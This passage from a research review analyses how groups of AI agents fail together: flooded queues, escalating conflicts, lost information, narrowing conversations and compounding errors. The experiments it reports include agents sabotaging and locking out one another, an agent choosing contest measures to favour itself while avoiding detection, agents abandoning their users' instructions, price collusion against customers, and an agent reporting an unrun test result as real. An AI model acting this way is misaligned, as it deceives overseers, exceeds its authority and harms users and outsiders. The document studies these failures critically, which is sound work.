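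*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) reports that a varied population of agents overloads a scarce resource more often than an identical one. However, the "identical" agents were independent coin flips whose odds Johnson had set to match capacity, while the varied ones ran on small, old models such as GPT-2. The result supports independent randomness rather than sameness. Identical agents that learned from experience did worst when the resource was scarce.

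Agents can also overload a shared resource when their choices are barely correlated. Mori and Johnson let groups of four agents compete for a resource that could serve two. Larger models overloaded it in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%, compared with about 31% expected from coin flips. The runs also differed in the agents' personalities and kind of randomness, so model size may not explain the gap. In groups of three told to be optimistic, overload reached 89% despite the weak correlation between choices, because the agents asked for the resource nearly every time.

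Whether similarity among agents matters also depends on the task. When Anthropic had a team of agents build a compiler, the agents worked well in parallel while they had hundreds of separate failing tests to choose from. When they moved on to compiling the Linux kernel, which is one giant task, every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes.

### The flooded queue

Anthropic's August 2026 job-queue experiment resembles the ten-agent channel. Agents had to manage job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, they soon set up background programs that each contacted the system 30 times a second to get their jobs in. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,500 requests.

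The flood clearly wasted effort, but we can't tell how many jobs the group lost to it because Anthropic doesn't report how many the system could have accepted from patient agents. The group lost three jobs if the system had room for 120, and 99% of its potential work if the system had room for 12,000. A run with one agent, or with several that a timer kept to a slow pace, would have shown how many jobs the system could accept.

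Similar floods have happened outside the laboratory. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* cites a case in which crawlers competing to download training data for language models accidentally took down some small code-hosting sites, and so could not download from them either.

Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on how to share such a system, but says its success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how inclined the model is to cooperate. There is reason for that caution, because in the same study's repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents could talk to each other and still all defected at once.

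In Sinishaw and colleagues' one-shot version, however, most models did better against a copy of themselves than they would have under mutual defection, the Nash benchmark. Similarity makes agents more likely to move together, whether towards cooperation or away from it.

In Anthropic's pricing experiment, by contrast, the agents cooperated at their customers' expense. Three to eight agents bought the same goods at the same wholesale price and resold them, each trying to maximise its own profit. Such sellers have an incentive to undercut each other until nobody makes any money. With a private channel, the agents began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. Because the harm fell on outsiders while the agents did well, this is not interaction collapse.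 The experiment also shows that such agents can all hold back when it benefits them, which makes the flooded queue look less like an inevitable result of their incentives.

### How conflict escalates

Agents on a crowded channel interfere with each other unintentionally, and conflict begins when one concludes that another is doing it on purpose. Suppose agent A replaces a program on a shared server, as its user asked, and agent B, working for someone else, finds that its own version is gone. B can't tell whether A is trying to stop it or doesn't know it exists.

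B restores its version and adds a safeguard to keep it there. A then finds its own work undone, apparently on purpose, and takes stronger measures. B may have been wrong at first to suspect A of obstructing it, but by now A is trying to do so. Because each agent takes the other's defences as evidence of hostility, the conflict can grow even if both want only to finish their jobs. Reid and colleagues list the underlying weakness, wrong assumptions about what other agents know and want, among the main ways groups of agents fail.

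Anthropic tested this with three agents based on the same model, each on its own virtual machine. All three had to rewrite the same Python program, the backend of a service running on a fourth machine, but each had instructions to use a different programming language. At first, none knew about the others. Each episode lasted four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 for each model.

All the models soon assumed that the others were hindering them deliberately, and they began to sabotage the others' work while protecting their own. They shut down one another's programs, blocked one another's access and disguised what they were doing, in increasingly aggressive ways. Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups:

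- **Force:** one agent locked the others out.
- **Passivity:** all the agents but one gave up and refused to take further part.
- **Truce:** all the agents agreed to a settlement, for example to stand down.
- **No settlement:** the conflict was still going on after four hours.

Most episodes with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. With Mythos 5, one of the newest models in the test, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. The 95% interval for 120 episodes is about 94% to 99%, far more precise than most results on groups of agents.

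Anthropic concludes that restraint does not rise with capability. The Mythos models often locked the other agents out before making peace, and in some episodes the winner reversed a lockout before the truce. A more skilful agent can use force sooner and more effectively. A count of final outcomes leaves this out, which can make more capable models seem more peaceable. Anthropic's models also differ in training, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of capability.

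A truce may also be a poor result for the users. In many of the truces, the agents apologised, removed their harmful code, explained the conflict and asked a human to step in. In several episodes with Mythos 5, however, they agreed among themselves to hold a contest that the best-performing language would win. In one, the agent working in Rust looked for performance measures that would seem neutral to the others but favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be caught choosing them for that reason. Rust won, and the other two agents kept to the agreement and abandoned their users' instructions, which they had no authority to do.

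### Which cases are interaction collapse

Whether the migration experiment contains interaction collapse depends on the viability limit. If each agent must deliver the service in its own language and the server can run only one version, no combination of actions could have let all three succeed. The failure of at least two agents was unavoidable from the moment their users gave the instructions, and a truce could only have affected which ones failed.

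Suppose instead that the limit is for each agent to keep its access to the server and remain able to work. All three agents could have met this limit by stopping to ask their users what to do. So if one agent locks another out for the rest of the run, and the second has no way back in, the second has suffered an avoidable collapse. Anthropic reports no solo baseline, but this limit hardly needs one, because an agent working alone has nobody to revoke its access. Showing that a lone agent can finish the migration in four hours would require a baseline.

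Lockouts that the winner reversed don't count as interaction collapse, because the agents recovered without outside help. Agents that stood down and called for a human stopped while they could still continue. Only longer runs could show whether the agents in the unsettled episodes would have stayed stuck.

The other cases have larger gaps.

| Case | Did an agent lose the ability to carry on? | Comparison alone or in other company | Test of unaided recovery | Verdict |
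|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job queue | unknown, as no limit was set | none | none | severe congestion, possibly collapse |
| Same branch name | no | none needed | none needed | a sign of similarity |
| Prisoner's dilemma | no | none | none | ordinary coordination failure |
| Price collusion | no | none needed | none needed | harm to outsiders |
| Agents never served (Mori and Johnson) | yes, if their job required the resource | an agent alone always gets it | none beyond 100 rounds | possible collapse of function |

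The last row refers to a few agents in Mori and Johnson's runs. Three held back so much that they never obtained the resource in 100 rounds. Three others asked for it in every round of their runs and never obtained it either, because too many agents asked each time. Any of them would have obtained it by asking if they had been alone. But the game didn't require agents to obtain the resource, and it awarded a point for staying away from an overload, so the cautious agents were partly doing what it rewarded.

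The migration experiment would benefit most from a control in which all three agents are instructed to use the same language. Their goals would then be compatible, but the agents would still be similar and unaware of one another. If they still locked each other out, the cause would be misreading, and if they didn't, the main cause of the original conflict would be the conflicting instructions.

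## Loss of information and variety in long exchanges

Agents that neither drain a resource nor fight can still fail together, because their conversation can continue after it has stopped being useful. A language model writes each message from the text in front of it, and in a group much of that text comes from other agents. If three agents have recommended the same option, a fourth that reads their messages is more likely to recommend it too, and its message then influences the next reader. A fact that only one agent has enters the conversation only if that agent mentions it.

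A fact that every agent knows is more likely to come up than a fact that only one agent knows. Suppose four agents each mention any fact they know with a probability of 30%, independently of one another. A fact that all four know comes up with a probability of 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, while a fact known to one agent comes up 30% of the time. If the right decision depends on four facts, each held by a different agent, the chance that all four come up is 0.3⁴, or 0.8%. The gap widens with ten agents, because a fact known to everyone then comes up 97% of the time, while a fact known to one still comes up 30% of the time.

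### Hidden profiles

In what psychologists call a hidden profile problem, the facts that everyone in a group shares favour a wrong answer, and the group can find the right one only by pooling what its members know separately. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, which found that groups given such problems spent far more of their discussion on shared information than on unique information, and solved them less often than groups whose members all had the full facts.

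Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, give an example in which four agents choose where to send people in an emergency. All four know that West City has hotels with supplies and lies across a bridge, that East Town has shelter and lies beyond a tunnel, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. Each also knows one thing that the others don't:

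- the river is just below the bridge;
- a dam upstream is about to release water;
- a supply truck was heading for the tunnel;
- a massive fire is blocking the truck.

The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the last two together rule out the tunnel, which leaves the driveway to North Hill. None of the four facts looks decisive alone, so an agent has little reason to insist on what it knows.

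On this and two similar tasks, GPT-4.1 agents chose correctly 0.8% of the time before discussion and 23.3% after it, compared with 73.3% when each agent had all the facts. People improved from 12.5% to 38.5%, compared with 60.4% when they had all the facts. Across 65 tasks and 15 models, groups averaged 30.1% accuracy, while single agents with complete information averaged 80.7%. Li and colleagues found that agents could use the missing facts once somebody disclosed them, but rarely asked what the others might know. More rounds of discussion did not close the gap, and larger groups did worse.

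Those models are now old. In 2026, Anthropic ran a hidden-profile test in which groups of four agents discussed scenarios such as hiring or buying property, then voted between two options. Over 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the right option by majority about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for groups of the other models. A single agent given all the facts was right close to 100% of the time.

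If four agents each voted by coin toss, the right option would win a majority, which takes at least three votes, in 5 of 16 cases, or 31%. The weakest groups did clearly worse than that, as one would expect if discussion reinforced misleading evidence. The margin of error is about four percentage points, so chance can't explain the lead of the Mythos 5 groups.

Telling agents to take lone dissenters more seriously is an obvious remedy, but it could make them easier to mislead. In a separate Anthropic test, an agent chose routes based on reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, accuracy stayed near 85% for Mythos 5 but fell to 62% for the Sonnet models. An agent that readily believes a lone dissenter would do better in the hidden-profile test but worse in this one.

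Other remedies look more promising. Li and colleagues recovered much of the loss with a simple, structured discussion protocol. In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) trained agents with a reward that depended only on the team's final decision. The training improved decisions and led agents to take part in the discussion more. It also brought more of the necessary facts into the conversation on one set of financial tasks, but not on another set that the agents had not trained on.

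Before any training, Park and colleagues compared teams with single agents on legal, medical, financial and software problems, using eight models. The success rate was 22.9 percentage points lower when the necessary facts were spread across a team than when one agent had them all. It fell by another 19.9 points when team members had to find their facts in longer source material. This second drop may have little to do with teamwork, because the single agent received its facts directly and might also have missed some if it had to find them in a long document.

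### Measuring variety

A conversation can also lose variety without losing any particular fact. To measure this, researchers usually turn each message into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. They then calculate a similarity for each pair of messages, which is 1 if the meanings match and about 0 if they are unrelated. The simplest measure of variety is the average distance:

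average distance = average of (1 − similarity) over all pairs

The Vendi score estimates how many distinct messages the set is worth. Researchers put the similarities in a square table, divide every entry by the number of messages, and find the table's eigenvalues λ, which show how the variation divides among independent directions of meaning. Then:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

Suppose a set contains two identical messages and one unrelated message. The three pairwise distances are 0, 1 and 1, which average 0.67. The eigenvalues are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, which give a Vendi score of 1.89, equivalent to slightly fewer than two distinct messages.

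| Three messages | Average distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| All unrelated | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Every pair one-third similar | 0.67 | 2.70 |
| Two identical, one unrelated | 0.67 | 1.89 |
| All identical | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The middle rows have the same average distance, but only the Vendi score reflects the duplicate. Neither measure depends on the quality of the messages, so three unrelated strings of gibberish could score close to the maximum, and a group that has correctly settled a question should score low.

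### Semantic collapse, with and without company

Semantic collapse occurs when the subject matter of a conversation narrows while its wording keeps changing. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) use a definition that also requires separate conversations to stay close in meaning. In their basic set-up, three copies of a model talk with no topic, roles or reward. They tested ten models, five of them in conversations of 1,000 rounds and the rest mostly over 200 rounds.

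In the long runs, the agents kept introducing new words, but the conversation soon stopped moving further from its original meaning. Over the last 500 rounds, its average distance in meaning from the first ten rounds was only 0.19. Human discussions on Reddit, matched for topic and length, ranged more widely.

"Collapse" is a strong word for some of these results. The Vendi score, divided by the number of text samples so that its maximum is 1, fell only from 0.716 early in the runs to 0.696 late. A separate analysis of word use shows a clearer decline, as the effective number of topics in each ten-round block fell from 2.4 to 1.6. Overall, the conversations covered few topics from the start and then narrowed somewhat.

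Kong and colleagues tried thirteen interventions, including different prompts, mixed groups of models, changes to memory, less sycophantic agents and unrelated text inserted every 30 rounds. None reliably restored coherent variety. The unrelated text changed the conversation only briefly. Raising the temperature to its highest setting made one model's vocabulary about 36 times as large (Phi-4), but the conversation's movement in meaning fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Training a model to be diverse made separate runs differ more, but only because each run degenerated into different nonsense.

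Most of these tests had three runs per model and condition, so they could easily have missed a useful remedy. For example, moving Phi-4 to AutoGen, a different framework for running group conversations, raised its movement within a run by an estimated 0.20. That would have more than doubled it, but with so few runs the estimate was not statistically significant.

In the condition that matters most for interaction collapse, Kong and colleagues let a single agent continue for 200 rounds with only its own earlier output to read. The table shows how its variety differed from that of a group of three. A positive number means the lone agent was more varied.

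| Model | Movement in meaning within a run | Distance between separate runs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | +0.05 | +0.22 |
| GPT-4-mini | 0.00 | −0.11 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.07 | −0.12 |
| Phi-4 | −0.06 | −0.28 |

If interaction reduced variety, the numbers should be positive. Only DeepSeek-V3 has positive numbers, and neither is statistically reliable. The reliable differences are those between separate runs of GPT-5.6 Luna and Phi-4, and they are negative, meaning that groups were more varied than lone agents. The best estimate is therefore that all of the loss comes from models reading their own output and none from interaction. This estimate is rough, because the margins of error within a run are about 0.1 and the scores themselves were often below 0.2. A moderate effect of interaction could have gone undetected.

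Monotony was harder to see in groups than when an agent worked alone. A lone agent's vocabulary stayed small, while groups kept producing new words for much the same content. Groups of five were no more reliably varied than groups of three. Kong and colleagues also tested groups of ten, but for only 30 rounds, which is too short to show what happens in a long exchange.

A possible mechanism involves induction heads, components that look up what followed a word earlier in the text and make the same continuation more likely. Kong and colleagues replayed conversations through a small model and examined its induction heads. In 61% of the cases examined, the model's top prediction was the continuation that had been most common earlier. This mechanism would work the same way for one agent or many, since a model's own earlier text is enough to trigger it.

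When agents in a group are copies of the same model, some of their similarity comes from the model rather than from their conversation. In a writing workshop that Anthropic ran with no set subject, several agents across separate runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

### Authority and group size

Interaction seems to matter more when agents have a task and assigned roles. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had groups of agents discuss ideas for AI research and write them up as proposals. They ran 50 sessions on each of 20 topics in every condition, then measured variety across the finished proposals. Their "diversity collapse" is a loss of variety across these proposals, so it can occur even if each discussion covers a wide range of ideas. Variety within a session tended to grow from round to round. The Vendi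 score, a measure of variety, matched human experts' judgement in 87% of comparisons.

The variety of ideas depended heavily on the group's composition. Groups of agents that played junior researchers had a Vendi score of 8.08, compared with 4.65 for groups of experts from different fields. Quality differed much less, with a language model giving the groups 7.88 and 8.50 out of 10, respectively. When everyone spoke as equals, senior agents produced more varied ideas than junior ones, so seniority alone was not the cause. Chen and colleagues blame the combination of expertise and hierarchy.

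Adding agents brought little extra variety. The Vendi score, which measures variety, fell from 1.03 per agent in groups of three to 0.47 per agent in groups of seven. The group totals were therefore about 3.1 and 3.3, so four more agents added the equivalent of about 0.2 distinct ideas.

Stronger models did not solve the problem either. Chen and colleagues compared single models and found that those trained more heavily to behave as developers want produced a narrower range of ideas, with little gain in quality. Groups produced more varied ideas when agents wrote down their own before reading anyone else's, or when they were split into changing subgroups. But subgroups reduced variety for o1-mini, a model built for reasoning, so the remedy may depend on the model.

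Chen and colleagues conclude that the loss comes mainly from how agents interact. This is compatible with the one-agent result, because they compared kinds of group with each other. Their comparisons show that a hierarchy can remove much of a group's variety, but not how much variety one agent would have kept by working alone on the same proposals. Kong and colleagues compared groups with a single agent, but in conversations with no task and no hierarchy.

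### Who takes part

Information can also fail to spread because a few agents dominate the conversation. In *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies*, Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026) studied Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents with 1.6 million registered accounts, where 93.5% of posts received no reply. Group discussions there degrade into a star pattern, in which a few very active agents broadcast and the others comment without interacting with one another. Lu and colleagues call this degradation "topological collapse".

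Their measure of equal participation starts with the number of threads that each member of a discussion has joined across the whole platform:

score = 1 − (average difference between two members / (2 × average number of threads per member))

If three members have each joined 10 threads, the score is 1. If one has joined 100 threads and the others one each, the differences between pairs are 99, 99 and 0, which average 66. The members joined an average of 34 threads, so the score is 1 − 66/68, or 0.03. Moltbook as a whole scored 0.413, compared with 0.691 for people meeting face to face at a conference and 0.524 for Reddit.

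The formula leaves out what anyone does inside the discussion. A thread in which one agent writes everything and two others add "I agree" scores 1 if all three are equally active elsewhere. The comparison with people also mixes the effect of the agents with the effect of the platform's feed and ranking rules, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge.

Lu and colleagues base their claim that this structure causes collective failure on 1,040 simulations of 100 simple agents that follow fixed rules and contain no language model. The simulations tested whether a new norm would spread. With 5% of agents as initial adopters, the norm reached 91% of agents when they met in pairs, but only 1.6% when they met in threes. With 15% as initial adopters, it reached 97% in threes. Lu and colleagues take this jump as proof that the shape of the interaction is decisive.

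However, the simulations' rule for adopting the norm changed along with the group size. In a pair, one adopter had a 5% chance of persuading its partner. In a group of three, an agent adopted the norm only if both of the others already had, so a lone adopter could never persuade anyone. This rule therefore built in the need for a critical mass. The simulations also had no condition with a dominant agent, the pattern they were supposed to explain.

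Lu and colleagues did include such a condition in a further experiment with 22 language models. The participation score barely varied between models, because the experimenters decided who joined which thread. But under identical conditions, almost none of the agents built on one model adopted the norm, while almost all of those built on two others did. This is hard to reconcile with the view that connections matter more than the agents themselves. These experiments also tested whether agents adopt a norm, not whether groups with more equal participation solve problems better.

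### When the loss becomes a collapse of function

A wrong vote in a hidden-profile test is usually just a worse result, because the agents still have their facts and one good question in the next round could bring those facts out. But a group that keeps choosing wrongly could fall below a limit set in advance, such as a rule that a team diagnosing faults is taken off the job if it gets more than half of them wrong. Of the groups Anthropic tested, only the Mythos 5 ones would probably meet that standard.

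Even then, the solo score near 100% doesn't establish interaction collapse, because the agent that earned it had everyone's facts. An agent working alone with only its own share would almost certainly choose wrongly, so testing for collapse requires changing an agent's partners. If an agent from one of the weaker groups joined three Mythos 5 agents and the new group met the limit, the agent's old group would have caused the earlier failure.

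Collapse also requires that the group be unable to recover, which becomes more likely over a long run. Agents on long tasks often replace old messages with summaries to save space. If a fact has a 95% chance of surviving each round of summarizing, its chance of surviving 20 rounds is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Once the last copy is gone, the agents can't recover the fact through discussion and need a log, a document or a person to supply it again.

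Semantic collapse, by contrast, looks difficult to recover from, since even repeated bursts of outside text had no lasting effect. But the agents lose variety alone as well as together, so by the test set out earlier, this is the decay of a single agent. The low variety of the research proposals is a poor result rather than a collapse, because nothing stopped the next group from producing a different idea.

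Loss of variety is most likely to stop a group from doing its job when that job requires disagreement. Suppose three agents review code for faults that its author missed, and after months of shared discussion they approve whatever the author believes is sound. Messages still arrive on time, and the number of completed reviews looks normal. To detect the failure, an operator could plant known faults and require the team to find a minimum share of them. If reviewers that had worked just as long without reading one another's comments still met that minimum, but the team fell below it and stayed there, the discussion would have destroyed the team's ability to review.

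## Breakdown of interdependent work over long runs

When agents build on one another's work, one agent's mistake becomes part of the next agent's input. But agents that work alone also fail on long tasks, so researchers have to subtract those failures before attributing the rest to interaction.

### How errors compound

Suppose a task has 100 steps, all of which must be right, and an agent gets each step right 99% of the time. Its chance of completing the task is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If four such agents must all get every step right, the chance is 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 2%.

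The success rate drops from 37% to 2% only because there are more steps, not because the agents work as a team. A lone agent doing all 400 steps would also succeed about 2% of the time, and four agents splitting the original 100 steps would succeed 37% of the time. Interaction lowers the success rate further when handoffs between agents can go wrong. If the four agents splitting the 100 steps make three handoffs, each with a 90% chance of going well, their success rate falls to 0.37 × 0.9³, or 27%.

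These figures assume that errors are independent and that nobody repairs them. Suppose a check after each step catches 90% of errors and the agent fixes those. The error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, so one agent completes 100 steps without an uncorrected error about 90% of the time, and four agents that must all be right succeed about 67% of the time. A checker built on the same model as the agent it checks may catch fewer than 90% of errors, because it may miss the same errors the agent does.

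The other assumption, that errors are independent, fails too. Song (2026), in *World Model Science*, found that errors in long runs are correlated in time. Suppose an agent makes no errors in half of its runs and gets 2% of steps wrong in the other half. Its average error rate is still 1%, but it completes 100 steps in 57% of runs instead of 37%. Correlation between agents has a similar effect. If four copies of a model always err on the same steps, the team succeeds 37% of the time instead of 2%, but no copy can catch another's mistake.

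*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* found breaking points where the success of GPT-5-mini and Claude-4-Sonnet dropped suddenly as web, operating-system, database and simulated robot tasks grew longer. This suggests that agents make more errors per step as a task grows, because a constant error rate would make success fall fastest at the start and more slowly later. Poor planning and forgotten instructions caused many of the failures. In one example, a user tells an agent never to touch the payments tables. Much later, the agent proposes deleting an index on them, although the instruction is still in the text it is working from.

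### Losing track of the world

One possible cause of such a sharp drop is that the agent loses track of its situation. Song and Cai (2026) tested this in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* with simulated puzzles, such as moving objects between rooms and containers in the right order. After each action, the agent updated a written record of the world's state, which Song and Cai compared with the true state.

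In the object puzzle, Claude Haiku 4.5 always succeeded when it had five things to track and never when it had 20 or more. A finer scan put the threshold at about 14. For other models, it ranged from about 10 (Llama-3 70B) to 19 (GPT-4o-mini).

Song and Cai then looked at failed runs near the threshold, across three kinds of puzzle and two models. In 71–78% of them, the agent's record had become badly wrong before the agent took its first invalid action, and in at most 3% the invalid action came first. The median gap was two steps, during which an operator who watches only for rejected actions sees nothing wrong. Song likewise found that agents can keep taking valid actions after their overall picture of the task has become incorrect.

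This is weaker evidence about long runs than the name "world-model collapse" suggests. The main experiment was limited to 40 steps and varied how much the agent had to track. Song and Cai tested task length separately and found a statistically significant effect, but they give no figures for its size. Their results show that an agent can fail suddenly when it has too much to track, but not how much sooner it fails when the run is longer.

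Every agent in these tests worked alone, so world-model collapse is the decay of a single agent. It may not be permanent, since Song found that agents in simulated physical tasks were not strongly trapped in their wrong beliefs.

### What other agents add

A lone agent's surroundings change mostly through its own actions, but an agent in a team also has to keep up with its colleagues' changes. Suppose each colleague has a 1% chance per step of changing something the agent relies on. If the agent goes ten steps without checking, the chance that its information is still correct is 74% with three colleagues, 40% with nine, and less than 0.1% with 79. An agent that starts work from an outdated version may then overwrite a colleague's changes, as the agents building a compiler did, or find that its own changes no longer fit.

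Handoffs can also change the meaning of information that was correct at the start. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, tested this in a simulated sales office with six agents. A finance manager personally leaned towards giving a customer an 18% discount, but the committee that had to approve it had never received a request. Only one agent saw the transcript of the discussion, and the others worked from summaries and records passed along the chain.

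About 94% of the first summaries left out how tentative the manager's support was. The customer database then made this worse because none of the four options in its status field fitted the situation. When two records disagreed about the discount, the agent that merged them chose the version closer to a firm commitment in 41 of 50 cases, and it never pointed out the contradiction. In 38 of 150 runs, the customer received an email that misstated whether the company had approved the discount or whether anyone had submitted it for approval.

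However, the chain of agents also removed errors. In 60 of the 96 runs that showed signs of a changed meaning, agents further along stopped the problem before it reached the customer. More than half of these catches came when a sales agent decided whether to send the email. Adding fields for approval details to the database didn't help. Misleading emails went out in 12 of 30 runs with the extra fields and nine of 30 without them, a difference that could easily be chance. Ma and colleagues suggest that agents may take a completed approval field as evidence that somebody has done the review.

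### Payments that are each allowed

Agents can also break a shared limit without misunderstanding any message. Suppose two agents share a budget of 10, and each checks only its own spending against that limit. If each spends 6, both checks pass, but the total is 12. *Global Coherence* (2026) proves that independent checks of this kind cannot protect a shared budget, and gives two remedies. One is a central ledger that checks the total before accepting any payment. The other is to give each agent a fixed quota, with the quotas adding up to the budget, but then one agent can't use what another leaves unspent.

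Ma and colleagues built a customer-service version of the problem. Five agents, responsible for support, retention, billing, service recovery and escalation, each handled one complaint from the same customer. Each agent could pay up to $20 without approval, but company policy capped total payments to the customer at $40 a quarter. The customer, played by another model, asked each agent for compensation and did not mention earlier payments.

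In 47 of 60 runs, payments that were each within the $20 limit added up to more than $40. This happened with all ten models tested. The count was 21 of 30 runs under mild pressure to meet performance targets and 26 of 30 under strong pressure.

Hidden totals explain only part of this, because the agents could look up earlier payments. In 33 of the 48 runs that exceeded the cap in any way, the agent that crossed it could already see the earlier total. In one run, the customer had received exactly $40 when the billing agent read the total and paid another $10. The service-recovery agent then read the $50 total and paid $15 more.

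Most of the agents probably didn't know about the cap, which appeared only in a handbook that they had to search. The agent that crossed the cap had searched the policy in six of the 48 runs and mentioned the cap in one. The agents also had reasons not to check the payment history. Checking took six simulated minutes, when their targets allowed six to ten minutes for the whole complaint, and paying the customer raised the satisfaction score.

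The test's setup therefore made overspending likely. It also had no condition in which a single agent handled all five complaints, so it can't show how much of the overspending came from dividing the work.

Ma and colleagues repaired the system by having one agent diagnose the failure from the records, another change the software, and a third review the change. The new payment software adds up everything the customer has received that quarter and refuses any payment that would push the total over the cap. In 20 new runs with one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, no total exceeded $40. The software should enforce the cap even if the agents are careless, so the result doesn't show that they became more careful.

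An audit of the 20 repaired runs reported other problems in nine, though Ma and colleagues judged one of these unproven. Repeatedly, the finance agent rejected a request and another agent then paid it under its own authority. The total stayed below the cap, but the rejection had no effect.

Fixed quotas would have been awkward here because splitting $40 into five equal shares gives $8 each, and a payment had to reach $10–15, depending on the complaint, to raise the satisfaction score.

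The same repair process worked less well for the discount emails, where three of 20 new runs still ended with a misleading message. After repairs to three other simulated workflows, the target failure did not recur in 20 runs of each. In one of these workflows, a specialist agent had been passing confidential information to employees who weren't allowed to see it. The repair attached the employee's permissions to each request.

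### Eighty agents building one game

Whether agents in a large team hinder one another depends on how much they rely on one another's work. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 open-source projects for security flaws, with a shared forum for coordination. The agents based on Mythos Preview found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the team's finds were in code the independent agents had not been told to search. Within the core code, the two approaches found a similar number of flaws per token. When one agent missed a flaw, the others' work was unaffected, and the team's size did not hurt its performance.

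Building one program together was much harder. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to create a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the group shared a forum and a code repository. Agents submitted their work as pull requests, proposed changes that become part of the program only when somebody merges them.

The share of changes merged by the end fell as the groups grew, and fell steeply for the two oldest models. Groups of 80 agents opened 876 pull requests with Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6, but merged few of them.

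| Model | Share of changes merged | How the agents divided the code |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | low in large groups | worked on the same files, and often abandoned changes that conflicted |
| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | high | mostly kept to their own files |
| Sonnet 5 | high | shared files more than the others |

Group size might have this effect because agents in larger groups are more likely to be editing the same file. If each agent is editing one of a program's 50 files, chosen at random, the chance that a given agent shares its file with another is 17% in a group of ten and 80% in a group of 80. Agents can avoid this overlap entirely by keeping to separate files.

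Anthropic measured sharing by the proportion of each file that other agents had written, weighted by the proportion the agent itself had written. For example, an agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another, with other agents writing the rest, would score 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.18. The median agent based on Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview scored low, and those agents merged their work successfully largely because they did very little of it together.

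Dividing the files is often sensible, and human programmers do it too. It becomes a problem when a feature needs changes in several files, because somebody has to make the parts fit, and a high merge rate doesn't show that anyone has. All the models produced bad games that didn't run at human speed and had baffling interfaces. Telling the agents which teams to form, or appointing one of them as chief executive, made little difference.

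Anthropic reports no run with a single agent, so a lone agent might have built an equally bad game. In the experiment, though, a much larger group of the older models got a smaller share of its changes into the program.

### The same maze, alone and in pairs

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Gap*, made the comparison with a lone agent that the game experiment lacks. They tested 32 models on mazes laid out on a six-by-six grid. In the paired version, each agent saw a map with about half of the squares hidden, and the two maps together showed the whole maze. The agents had to agree on every move. In one of the solo versions, a single agent received both partial maps, so it had the same information as the pair. The score was the share of the route completed:

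score = (shortest route from the start − distance still to go) / shortest route from the start

About half of the models solved nearly every maze when they worked alone with a complete map. Splitting the map in two lowered the scores of about a third of the models, even though one agent still had both parts. Almost every model did worse when it had to work with a copy of itself than when it worked alone with the split map. The drop was especially large for some small models trained to imitate larger ones.

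Many pairs failed because they never agreed on how to describe the maze. In one conversation, an agent gave each position as row then column, and its partner read it as column then row. The start and goal were at (1,1) and (5,5), which are the same in either order, so the misunderstanding wasn't obvious at first.

The opening message mattered a great deal. OpenAI's o3 began by explaining its coordinates and describing its whole map, while the smaller GPT-4.1-mini tended to suggest a first move. Both could solve mazes alone, but their scores in pairs were very different:

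| Agent that spoke first | Partner | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | o3 | 0.88 |
| o3 | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | o3 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.39 |

When GPT-4.1-mini spoke first, o3 partly copied its partner's style and stopped trying to establish the whole map. Davidson and colleagues also had o3 write only the opening message before a copy of GPT-4.1-mini replaced it, and that one message raised the pair's score substantially. Bringing in o3 later helped less, and least after the two weaker agents had talked for a long time. A poor convention that agents adopt early can therefore be hard to correct, which is a particular worry in long runs.

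These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may communicate better. The comparison is still useful because both versions contained the same information, and pairs had more chances to reason than a lone agent. It supports the *CooperBench* result, in which pairs of coding agents succeeded about half as often as one agent doing both jobs. But a pair that fails one maze can still attempt the next, so this is ordinary coordination failure rather than interaction collapse.

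### When a team can no longer make progress

Most research on failed teams begins with a task that went wrong. One example is MAST, a classification of failures that Cemri, Pan and colleagues published in 2025. As Ma and colleagues describe it, MAST has 14 failure types, based on annotated records from seven software frameworks for running teams of agents. The models in those records are now old, so how often each type occurred is a poor guide to current agents, but the types may still be useful labels.

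Ma and colleagues ran their own auditing agent on 100 records from the MAST collection, and it reported 29 problems. In one, an agent passed on the output it expected from a test it hadn't yet been able to run. The planning agent took this for a real result and declared the software fixed. A common problem was that an agent treated the previous agent's guess or unfinished step as an established fact.

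Ma and colleagues start from a broken rule instead of a failed task. The customer-service agents could resolve every complaint and still break a rule by overspending. Neither approach establishes whether the team could have kept working, which is what matters for interaction collapse. The agents that overspent could all still answer the next complaint, and a team that wrongly declares software fixed can usually reopen the job.

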